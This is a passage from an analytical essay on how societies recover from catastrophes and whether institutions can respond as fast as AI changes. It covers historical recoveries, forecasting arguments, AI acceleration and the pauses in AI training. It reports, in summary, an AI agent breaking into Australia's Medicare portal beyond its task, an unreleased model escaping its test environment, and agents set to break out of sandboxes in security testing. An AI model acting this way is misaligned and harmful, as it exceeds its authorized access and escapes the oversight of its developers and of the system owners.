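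Even the cities hit by atomic bombs returned to their prewar growth paths, Nagasaki by about 1960 and Hiroshima by about 1975. They recovered partly because refugees came home. Davis and Weinstein also emphasize the advantages of a location that bombs do not remove, such as a harbour or a plain.

A later paper, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2008), tested directly for thresholds. If a city's industries depend on having enough suppliers and skilled workers nearby, severe damage might push the city into permanent decline or a different line of business. The paper found no sign of this in eight manufacturing industries. Japanese cities typically regained both their share of manufacturing and the particular industries they had before the war. This is good evidence against a threshold within one country at that level of damage. But both papers compare cities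 with one another, so neither can show what would have happened if Japan as a whole had been unable to rebuild.

German cities recovered less uniformly. In *The strategic bombing of German cities during World War II and its impact on city growth* (2004), Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm used a similar method and found that bombed cities in West Germany tended to regain their relative size, while those in East Germany did not. The researchers think the most likely reason is the two states' different economic systems. If so, recovery depended on the institutions that governed rebuilding as well as on the damage.

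### When people survived but their society did not

A society can disappear even though its people survive. Monte Albán, a Zapotec hilltop city in southern Mexico, was the leading settlement in its valley for more than a thousand years before it declined in the ninth century. Some scholars blame drought and war. But other towns in the valley grew as the city shrank, including some in even drier places, which suggests that people moved away rather than died. Hoyer and colleagues think many of them were escaping growing inequality and concentrated power, so for them the end of the city may have been a solution. The city never regained its position, but the Zapotec language and many Zapotec customs survive today.

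In other cases, newcomers took over. The Sasanian Empire in Persia fell to Muslim armies in the seventh century, during a period of disease and climatic stress. Most of its people survived under new rulers, so the population could recover even though the state did not.

After 1492, European diseases, war and forced labour killed most of the indigenous population of the Americas over several generations. The total population eventually rose above its former level, but much of the increase came from European settlers, enslaved Africans and their descendants. Indigenous peoples did not regain their former share of the population or, in most places, control of their land.

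### What made recovery possible

Five conditions helped in several of these cases:

- **Time to rebuild.** England avoided a second catastrophe on the scale of 1348 while its population slowly regrew. Many prehistoric regions were less fortunate and entered a new downturn before they had recovered from the last.
- **Unharmed neighbours.** Japanese villages took in millions of people from the cities, and the American occupation imported food after the war.
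- **Surviving knowledge.** Japan lost much of its machinery but kept most of the engineers and workers who knew how to build and run more.
- **Simple subsistence.** Most households in fourteenth-century Europe grew food with hand tools and animals, so they could keep eating when trade broke down.
- **Institutions able to reform, or at least to keep working.** The Ottoman state maintained its water systems through the crisis, while the Qing let their granaries decay.

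Premise 1 is strongest on fallbacks and unharmed regions. Nobody had to plan subsistence farming as a fallback, because most people already lived by it. Unharmed regions sent aid, and they also gave people somewhere to move, as happened in the Four Corners and around Monte Albán.

The evidence that recovery depends on having time to respond is weaker. Medieval doctors did not know what caused plague and could do little to stop it. The firebombing of Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945 killed perhaps 100,000 people before morning. Both societies had almost no chance to limit the initial harm, yet they recovered, and the time after the disaster mattered most. A long warning did not guarantee a good response either. The Qing responded poorly even though the pressures on them grew for decades. The second premise, that shocks will leave less time to respond, is therefore not enough by itself to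 make recovery unlikely.

Outside help was not always necessary. The Black Death struck most of Europe, North Africa and the Middle East within a few years, so few regions could spare workers for the others. England recovered largely from within, partly because plague leaves fields, tools and buildings intact. Japan lost buildings and machines, but its survivors could replace them. None of these cases shows how a society would recover if a disaster killed most of its people, destroyed most of its tools and buildings, and left no unharmed region to help.

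## How much past survival says about future crises

Past recoveries are good evidence that we will recover from the next crisis only if that crisis resembles earlier ones in whatever made recovery possible. Similarly, a bridge that has carried carts for 200 years is probably safe for another cart, but its record is a poor guide to whether it can carry a lorry.

### Which past cases count

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as similar to a new one. Most events belong to several classes, and the choice between them can decide whether recovery looks likely. Suppose that AI agents handling payments fail worldwide in 2030. As a software outage, this event has thousands of precedents, nearly all of which ended within days. As a global shock to industrial economies, it has perhaps half a dozen since 1914, and as the failure of an economy that relies on AI agents, it has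 none. A larger class supplies more data about less similar events, and no rule settles how to weigh the amount of data against the similarity.

Most historical evidence comes from local crises that struck societies of farmers or foragers. Seth Baum argues in *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks* (2023) that even our species' survival of natural hazards for about 200,000 years is a poor guide to the danger they pose now. That danger also depends on how a society lives. A solar storm strong enough to wreck power grids would not have harmed a band of foragers.

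Modern societies also have vaccines, weather forecasts and telephones, which the farmers of 1348 lacked, so the medieval record may make modern societies look more fragile than they are. In 2020 a pandemic closed businesses on every inhabited continent and world output fell by about 3%, but output passed its earlier level the next year. That recovery is one of the few global precedents and is encouraging, though the pandemic left farms, power stations and telephone networks intact.

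The claim that "we always recovered" is true only of humanity as a whole. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that genocide wiped out several Native American peoples. He calls a risk endurable if its victims could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would annihilate them or cripple them irreversibly. He reserves "existential" for risks that are both terminal and global. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this classification puts planetary-scale historical violence in a lesser category.

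Humanity's past survival may be a poor guide to how a tightly connected world would fare in a crisis. For most of history, humanity consisted of many separate societies, and some survived when others fell. Suppose ten societies each have a 5% chance of collapsing in a given century. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten collapse is about one in ten trillion. If they are so interdependent that they all survive or collapse together, it is 5%. The species could therefore survive every past crisis even though individual societies sometimes collapsed. A global society might resemble one of those societies more than it resembles the species, although the world is not yet that closely connected and a collapse need not be permanent.

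### What a record without a disaster can rule out

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a way to estimate the chance of an event from a limited record, the rule of succession. Assume that the event has the same unknown chance p in every period, and that before looking at the record we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of n periods without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so an uneventful record favours small values of p. Averaging p with these weights gives the chance that the event happens in the next period:

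∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For a permanent global collapse, the result depends on where the record starts:

- Since farming began, about 100 centuries have passed without one. The chance for the next century is 1/102, or about 1%.
- Since 1945, when nuclear weapons first existed, eight decades have passed. The chance for the next decade is 1/10, or 10%.
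- Since generative AI came into wide use, four years have passed. The chance for the next year is 1/6, or about 17%.

These figures are not forecasts. The same rule would give a 17% chance that a new variety of tomato, on sale for four years, will end civilization next year. With no record, the rule gives 50% because it treats every value of p as equally likely, and four years of data lower that only to 17%. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, gives about 0.5%, 6% and 10% instead.

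The choice of reference class matters even more. After n periods without an event, Laplace's assumptions also give a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one will occur in the next m periods. For the next decade, the record since farming began gives about 0.1% if we count it as 1,000 decades. The record since 1945 gives 10%, and the record since generative AI came into wide use gives 67%. The 67% figure is not credible, but the 0.1% figure is no more credible if AI has changed the risk.

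A short record without a crisis is weak evidence of safety because it could easily occur even if the risk were large. If an event had a 50% chance of happening each year, four years would still pass without it about 6% of the time. A hundred centuries without the event are far more informative, since even a 5% chance per century would allow such a run only about 0.6% of the time. But that calculation assumes a constant chance, and the modern argument is that the chance has risen.

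### When the first error may be the last

People usually deal with new dangers by trial and error. Bostrom's examples include poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics, the Chernobyl disaster and the two world wars. Disasters of these kinds have happened many times, and people have changed their habits and institutions in response. He argues that this method cannot work for existential risks because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People would have to foresee the first such disaster and pay to prevent it. He also doubts that their fear would match the danger, since neither human instincts nor culture developed in response to such disasters.

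Bostrom extends this reasoning to war. In an extreme case, he would accept a preemptive attack on a country that refused to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere, because waiting for a demonstration of the danger might be fatal. But a government that acts before it has the evidence may start a war over a danger that does not exist.

Bostrom's argument is weaker for hazards that vary in severity. According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone. Survivors of such a disaster could learn from it. People can also learn from much smaller failures. Bostrom recommends better monitoring, drugs and quarantine plans for ordinary epidemics on the grounds that they would also reduce the risk from an extreme one.

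The room for error depends on the technology. Bostrom suggests that imperfect enforcement may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a few cheats do limited damage. He contrasts them with hypothetical microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild, where a single release could be terminal. AI could cause both kinds of harm. Faulty trading software can lose a thousand dollars or a billion, so banks can learn from the small losses, but people might not get a second chance after losing control of a machine far more capable than themselves. Bostrom's argument is a reason for caution about the second kind of harm, but not evidence that it is likely.

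### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that history looks safer than it was because nobody would be here to count a catastrophe that had killed everyone. Their term "anthropic shadow" refers to the part of possible history that no observer could find in their own past.

Their simplest model has two quantities: P, the chance of a catastrophe in a given period, and Q, the chance that humans survive one. In their example the catastrophe is a supervolcanic eruption, the period is a million years, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Imagine 1,000 planets in this position. About 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of these. People also remain on the 500 planets without an eruption, which makes 550 planets where someone can study the rocks. Only 50 of them, or one in 11, have an eruption to find. If the inhabitants took one in 11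 as the chance of an eruption, they would underestimate the true figure by a factor of 5.5. In general the factor is

(1 − P + PQ)/Q

which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that past frequencies deserve no confidence at all as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

"Anthropic Shadow" applies the idea mainly to natural hazards such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. A hazard falls in the shadow if it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its frequency is uncertain enough, and estimates of that frequency rest largely on records from the earth. Other evidence can reduce the bias. For example, astronomers can look for asteroids directly instead of counting the craters earlier ones left.

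Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because a long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, people have only about six chances in a million of surviving 20 periods. If P is one in 11, the chance is about 18%, so people who have survived that long are far more likely to live on a planet with the lower P. The factor of 5.5 comes from assuming a value of P and calculating the frequency survivors would observe, whereas real observers know the frequency and have to estimate P. Thomas shows that the evidence from survival cancels the bias in what survivors observe, so the observed frequency is a good estimate of P over a long enough record.

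Thomas supports this with a thought experiment about a Martian who studies the earth. She would exist even if eruptions had killed everyone here, so she could observe any catastrophe on earth. He argues that if she and a human know the same facts about the earth's history, they should reach the same estimate, because being the human rather than the Martian gives no information about volcanoes.

Toby Crisford reached a similar conclusion in the EA Forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). In one of his examples, a player of Russian roulette chooses at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. She pulls the trigger and survives. Her survival is evidence that she chose the safer gun, which gives her a reason to keep it for a second round. A player who always keeps the same gun survives both rounds about half the time, while one who always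 switches survives both about one time in 1,000.

Neither critic claims to have settled everything. Thomas relies on a contested principle about how people should treat known chances when the outcome affects how many observers exist. Crisford, who calls his own position extremely uncertain, finds that there is still a shadow if there are many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. He considers that choice of comparison arbitrary, so this is another reference-class problem. The critics still seem to have the better argument, since anyone who holds that survival is uninformative must also explain why the player should not care which gun she holds.

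The shadow would be weaker for a collapse than for extinction, because a collapse leaves survivors whose descendants could dig up the ruins. In the model, Q becomes the chance that people remain to examine the past. Raising Q from 0.1 to 0.9, with P still at 0.5, lowers the factor from 5.5 to about 1.06. Some selection might remain if the descendants lived as foragers and never studied their history. But archaeologists have found many fallen cities and no earlier industrial civilization, so most likely there never was one and the world has never had to recover from the fall of one.

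If we reject the anthropic shadow, long survival is again evidence that the risk of natural extinction is low, but it is little evidence about the risk from new technologies. Thomas's model assumes that P stays the same, and he grants that people have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

### Why forecasts of ruin failed

People have adapted under such different conditions that optimists can expect them to adapt again, even if the next crisis is unlike earlier ones. People have also come through many near misses, and forecasters of imminent ruin have a poor record. There was no nuclear war even by 1980, the horizon of von Neumann's essay. How reassuring this is depends on whether societies avoided ruin through resilience, luck or deliberate prevention, or whether the danger was never real.

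Food is the best example of adaptation. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. World population has more than doubled since then because farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice and used more fertilizer and irrigation. Foundations and governments funded some of the research behind these changes because they feared famine, so this was partly prevention too. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply, and Bostrom (2009) writes that Malthus would eventually be right if social and economic conditions somehow froze in their present state. On this view, such predictions have failed because people kept changing how they lived, and will keep failing only while people can continue to do so.

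The avoidance of nuclear war is the best example of survival through luck. Bostrom notes that some of the best-informed people at the time seriously feared such a war. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Peace was at least as likely as war at those odds, so the peaceful outcome does not show that he was wrong. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the alarm was false, but another officer might have guessed differently.

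A long series of near misses is nevertheless some evidence of resilience. Suppose each near miss has a 1% chance of ending in war if safeguards are good and a 20% chance if they are bad. The chance of surviving ten is then about 90% with good safeguards and 11% with bad ones, so survival is about eight times as likely with good safeguards. This evidence would be weaker if the same few officers or procedures had stopped several of the ten, because the events would not be independent tests.

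A near miss can also do damage that makes the next crisis harder to survive. A commenter on *A Pin and a Balloon*, a LessWrong post about the anthropic shadow, compares a tank that shells have missed in a dozen battles with a plane that is full of holes and can still fly but cannot land. The tank is no more vulnerable in the next battle than any other tank, but the plane is in much greater danger than its survival suggests. The same is true of a bank that escapes failure by spending its reserves.

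Some forecasts failed because there was no danger. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom says this is now known to be physically impossible, so surviving the test is not evidence of resilience. The year 2000 computer problem is harder to classify. Many experts expected computers that stored years as two digits to fail when 2000 began, but few important systems did. Programmers had spent years correcting them, but countries such as Italy that had spent much less also had few failures, so part of the danger was probably exaggerated.

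In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit the gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the limits, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. The warning was right and acting on it prevented a disaster, but someone who counted only disasters would record it as another false alarm. Governments also had time to act, because the damage built up slowly enough that a treaty agreed thirteen years after the warning still worked.

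## Whether institutions can respond as fast as technology changes

The modern argument's second premise is that shocks in an economy that relies on AI will leave much less time to respond than the slow thinning of the ozone layer did. A slow response does not necessarily make a crisis permanent, but it can make it much larger. How much larger depends on how fast the harm grows.

### What a delay costs

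Institutions take time to respond because someone must detect and identify the harm, people with authority must decide what to do, and others must carry out the decision. If criminals used AI agents for a new kind of fraud, banks might take six months to see that scattered losses had the same cause, regulators might take a year to agree on a rule, and banks might take another six months to change their systems.

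If the harm doubles at regular intervals, it grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(L/d)

where L is the delay and d is the doubling time. With the 24-month delay in this example, a fraud that doubles every year grows fourfold. One that doubles every four months goes through six doublings and grows 64-fold. Cutting the delay to 8 months brings the factor back to 4, so to keep up, a society has to shorten its delay in proportion to the doubling time.

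Speeding up one part of the response is often not enough. If the banks spotted the faster fraud immediately, 18 months of delay would remain and losses would still grow about 23-fold. If the regulators decided instantly but nothing else changed, losses would still grow eightfold.

Harms that spread by doubling eventually run out of victims, but the fastest can do so before institutions have time to respond. Protection against them has to be in place beforehand. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers, at first doubled its infections about every 8.5 seconds. It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Nobody could have organized a response in that time, but Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, which protected the machines whose owners had installed it.

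AI's own rate of progress should not go into the formula, because harm may grow faster or slower than that. If the length of task that an agent can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about a hundredfold in 24 months, but harm also depends on how many people use the agents, what they use them for and how well others defend their systems. Better agents might cause no extra fraud if banks check payments carefully, or one new ability might expose millions of accounts overnight. Rapid progress also makes lawmaking harder, because a rule that takes two years to write may describe systems that hardly anyone still uses.

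### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could soon drive a hundred years of technological progress in ten. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

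MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up much more than human thought, discussion and official schedules, which would leave people less time to respond to each change. They compare this to a century in which the same inventions arrive but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, this problem would not arise, because events would unfold as before, only sooner.

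Their forecast begins with human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to contribute as much, and estimate that on early 2025 trends it was growing at least 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. They think AI will probably match the whole human research effort within two decades, and perhaps within a few years. Total research effort would then begin to grow far faster than it ever has.

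More effort does not bring progress in proportion, so they use a standard equation from growth economics:

g = α S^λ A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 3/4 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so 100 times as much effort speeds up progress only about 30-fold. They set β at 2.4 because new ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

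For technology to advance at ten times its usual pace, S must first jump about 21.5-fold, since 21.5 to the power 3/4 is about 10. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Over a decade, S grows about 620-fold (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰), a little less than one doubling a year. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The equation then gives more than 300 years of progress.

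This calculation counts only thinking, while research also needs laboratories, materials and time. A ten-year drug trial takes ten years no matter how many researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance enough to make up for slower fields, and that abundant thinking would make each experiment more useful. They also try an equation in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. In that equation, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises growth only slightly above the level they need, even before they allow for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that their case is then no longer clear.

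Events in 2026 fit the prediction that mathematics would speed up early. *AI #196*, a November issue of a weekly newsletter, reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But mathematics needs no laboratory, so this success is weak evidence of how fast medicine or manufacturing can advance.

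MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI systems far more intelligent than people could handle some of the resulting problems, but not all. New weapons might arrive before AI that could defend against them. Early decisions about who owns resources in space, or what rights digital minds have, could set precedents that are hard to reverse. Rival powers may be willing to agree to share the benefits of advanced AI only while none of them knows who will lead. Institutions take years to build, so people would have to start before the need was obvious. These points are reasons to prepare even if the forecast is uncertain, as MacAskill and Moorhouse intend, but they do not show that most mistakes made in a hurry would be permanent.

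### Why adoption may be slower

New technology affects most people only after organizations start to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to spread over decades. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as the large language model, from building products with it, such as an AI code editor. People must then adopt the products and adapt their work to them. He warns that testing a model does not show whether a product based on it is useful.

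Electricity spread slowly through American factories. Electric motors provided less than 5% of their mechanical power in 1899 and about half by 1920. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David argued that the large gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, once firms had redesigned their factories around the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals, which need evidence, new procedures and regulatory approval before they rely on a new system.

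Early data on AI also showed a lag between adoption and economic effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to payroll records. They found that workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, with no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common at work, so the results are a poor guide to what agents will do.

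The results from 2026 support each side on different points. The gains from agents in research at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that AI companies can adopt their own tools quickly, which is enough to start the kind of acceleration MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. But the leading models' poor results on Epoch AI's real work fit the gap between models and products that Narayanan emphasizes. None of this evidence measures productivity across the economy, so it doesn't show how soon the acceleration will reach other industries.

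AI adoption may start slowly and then speed up. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognizable by 2035. But it argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. Unlike electricity, AI could help to design its own successor. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with forecasters who expect much faster change, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until far more capable and general systems existed, and that it would no longer be one if such systems came into use soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about when such systems will come into use.

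Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, which would help whether AI becomes superintelligent or remains a normal technology. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A review on the legal site Jotwell adds that their argument does not weaken the case for laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

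Slow adoption also matters because an organization that does not yet depend on AI can still fall back on its older way of working. But slow adoption does not protect the organization from AI agents that other people run.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that the Australian government had not chosen to use entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run its own instructions on the Medicare server and retrieved both public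 and non-public files.

The dates below are in Australian time. The last one comes from adding the nine days between OpenAI's e-mail and the notice to the prime minister's office.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
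| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |

Detection took up to 54 of the 88 days before Services Australia confirmed the flaw. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of its agents' past runs, and the government's systems did not detect it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

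OpenAI then took 29 more days to tell the agency. It spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to its statement in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It e-mailed an address that the public uses to report security flaws, and the message waited there almost 36 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

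Much of this delay had little to do with the speed of AI, since a direct telephone call in August would have saved about a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted to Albanese that the company's protocols had not been good enough. The Australian government has set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027, so a legal response will take at least several more months.

The delay probably did not multiply the harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept its access, and the harm from a single intrusion does not double every few months. But the flaw remained unconfirmed for almost three months, during which someone with worse intentions might have found it. This case shows how long a response can take when one organization notices a problem first and another has to fix it, though people would presumably move faster if hospitals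 were visibly failing.

### Using AI to respond faster

AI can also shorten the response delay, for example by finding flaws in software. After one of its research models gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An attacker could have used the Brotli flaw to run code on other people's systems.

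Brotli's maintainers had already fixed the flaw in its source code in February, without realizing that it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. AI sped up detection, but people still had to publish the update, and everyone who uses Brotli has to install it. The Slammer worm spread because many people had not installed a patch that already existed.

Medicine has similar bottlenecks. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020, but the United States didn't authorize it until December. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved less than a week. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the results of its main trial, possibly because regulators had to give at least 15 days' public notice. A government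 could shorten this period without AI, though the notice also gives outsiders time to raise objections.

AI advisers could help officials compare options, but people would still need time to read the advice, argue and agree. Governments could remove that delay by letting AI systems decide, but they would lose the human check that was part of the reason for the delay.

Attackers can use the same tools, so AI reduces the harm done before institutions respond only if it shortens the response delay by a larger proportion than the doubling time. If AI halved both, 2^(L/d) would not change. Suppose instead that in the fraud example AI makes detection instant, saving six months, but also shortens the doubling time from twelve months to six. The total delay falls from 24 months to 18, yet the losses grow eightfold instead of fourfold.

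Institutions may not keep up with new technology, which is one reason to develop protective technology first. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom called for "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related proposal in 2023 called "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for defence. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly propose starting work now on AI tools for collective decisions and removing rules that needlessly prevent governments from using advanced AI.

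Von Neumann's objection to bans applies here too, because an agent that finds flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for a thief. The proposal works better for technologies of little use in an attack, such as air filters that remove viruses, offline copies of records, and automatic security updates. Even with flaw-finding agents, a head start of a few months would help defenders if they used it to update their systems.

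### Whether anyone can slow the technology down

Slowing the technology would help institutions keep up, just as speeding up their response would. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI progress if necessary. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argues that the world lacks the technical and political tools to do this and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

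Companies have since slowed down alone, though briefly. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September after the incident that led to the search for flaws, and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The safety organizations METR and Redwood Research have reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its main safeguards, but neither organization has verified this.

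Anthropic's delay is longer and did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI depend on how people build and govern it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and its protection against theft. The delay was still in force in early December. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January, but that smaller experiments continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

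These pauses are short compared with the time institutions need. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that agents can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks and about 7% in 11 days. By this measure, pauses of those lengths could prevent at most that much growth, even if they stopped all progress at the company. Task length would still increase a hundredfold during a two-year law-making process.

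Outsiders also have trouble checking a company's account of its own delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to begin the training, and that it released new models in November as its shares were about to go on sale. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because the company mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore reasonable evidence that one company can choose to slow part of its work, but weak evidence that it will make a large sacrifice to do so.

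Amodei now wants a law that binds every leading US developer. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his proposals include independent tests, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed flexible limits on how far such systems may surpass people, according to UA.News.

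Any such limit requires a way to measure progress. *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and has published its own models' improvement on it. A regulator could track perplexity, but it would not directly show whether a model could break into a hospital's computers.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States, where President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass a bill, but the White House may resist it. Governments can also prepare now so that they can react quickly later. In an earlier essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes measures for doing this, such as laws that require AI companies to disclose more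 about their models.

Even a US law would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. If US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the United States could probably limit its own companies' resources without losing its whole lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which is far longer than any American lead and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. The two estimates are compatible because a country may be able to slow down alone for some months but need its rivals' consent to slow down for several years.

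## Financial crises when machines trade and move deposits

Finance is the best place to test the second premise because exchanges and banks record the time of each trade and withdrawal. Computers already do much of the trading, and AI agents have begun trying to use bank customers' accounts.

### How a run works

In a run, people rush to withdraw their money, and the more people they expect to withdraw, the more reason each has to do the same. Suppose 100 people each have $1,000 in a bank, which keeps $20,000 in cash and has lent out the other $80,000. The borrowers will repay in full next year, but the bank could sell the loans today for only 75 cents on the dollar.

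| Depositors who leave today | Loans the bank must sell | Left for each depositor who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | $1,000 |
| 50 | $40,000 | $800 |
| 65 | $60,000 | $571 |
| 80 | all $80,000 | nothing |

The first 80 people to withdraw get their full $1,000. Someone who expects only a few others to withdraw can safely stay and earn interest. Someone who expects 50 to withdraw does better by withdrawing too, and someone who expects 90 to withdraw has to hurry to be among the first 80. Each of these expectations can come true because people act on it, so a bank with sound loans may last for decades or fail in a day, depending on what its depositors expect.

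The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this logic in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). Deposit insurance stops a run because insured depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw. In the United States it covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Shareholders have no such guarantee, and each sale lowers the price for the next seller, so markets can have something like a run too.

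### What AI changes in the theory

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024, revised July 2025) models a run as a game between human investors and AI systems. After a shock, each investor chooses whether to stay or to run by selling or withdrawing. The strength of the financial system, θ, is the share of investors whose departure would break it. If θ is 0.3, a crisis occurs when 30% or more of investors run.

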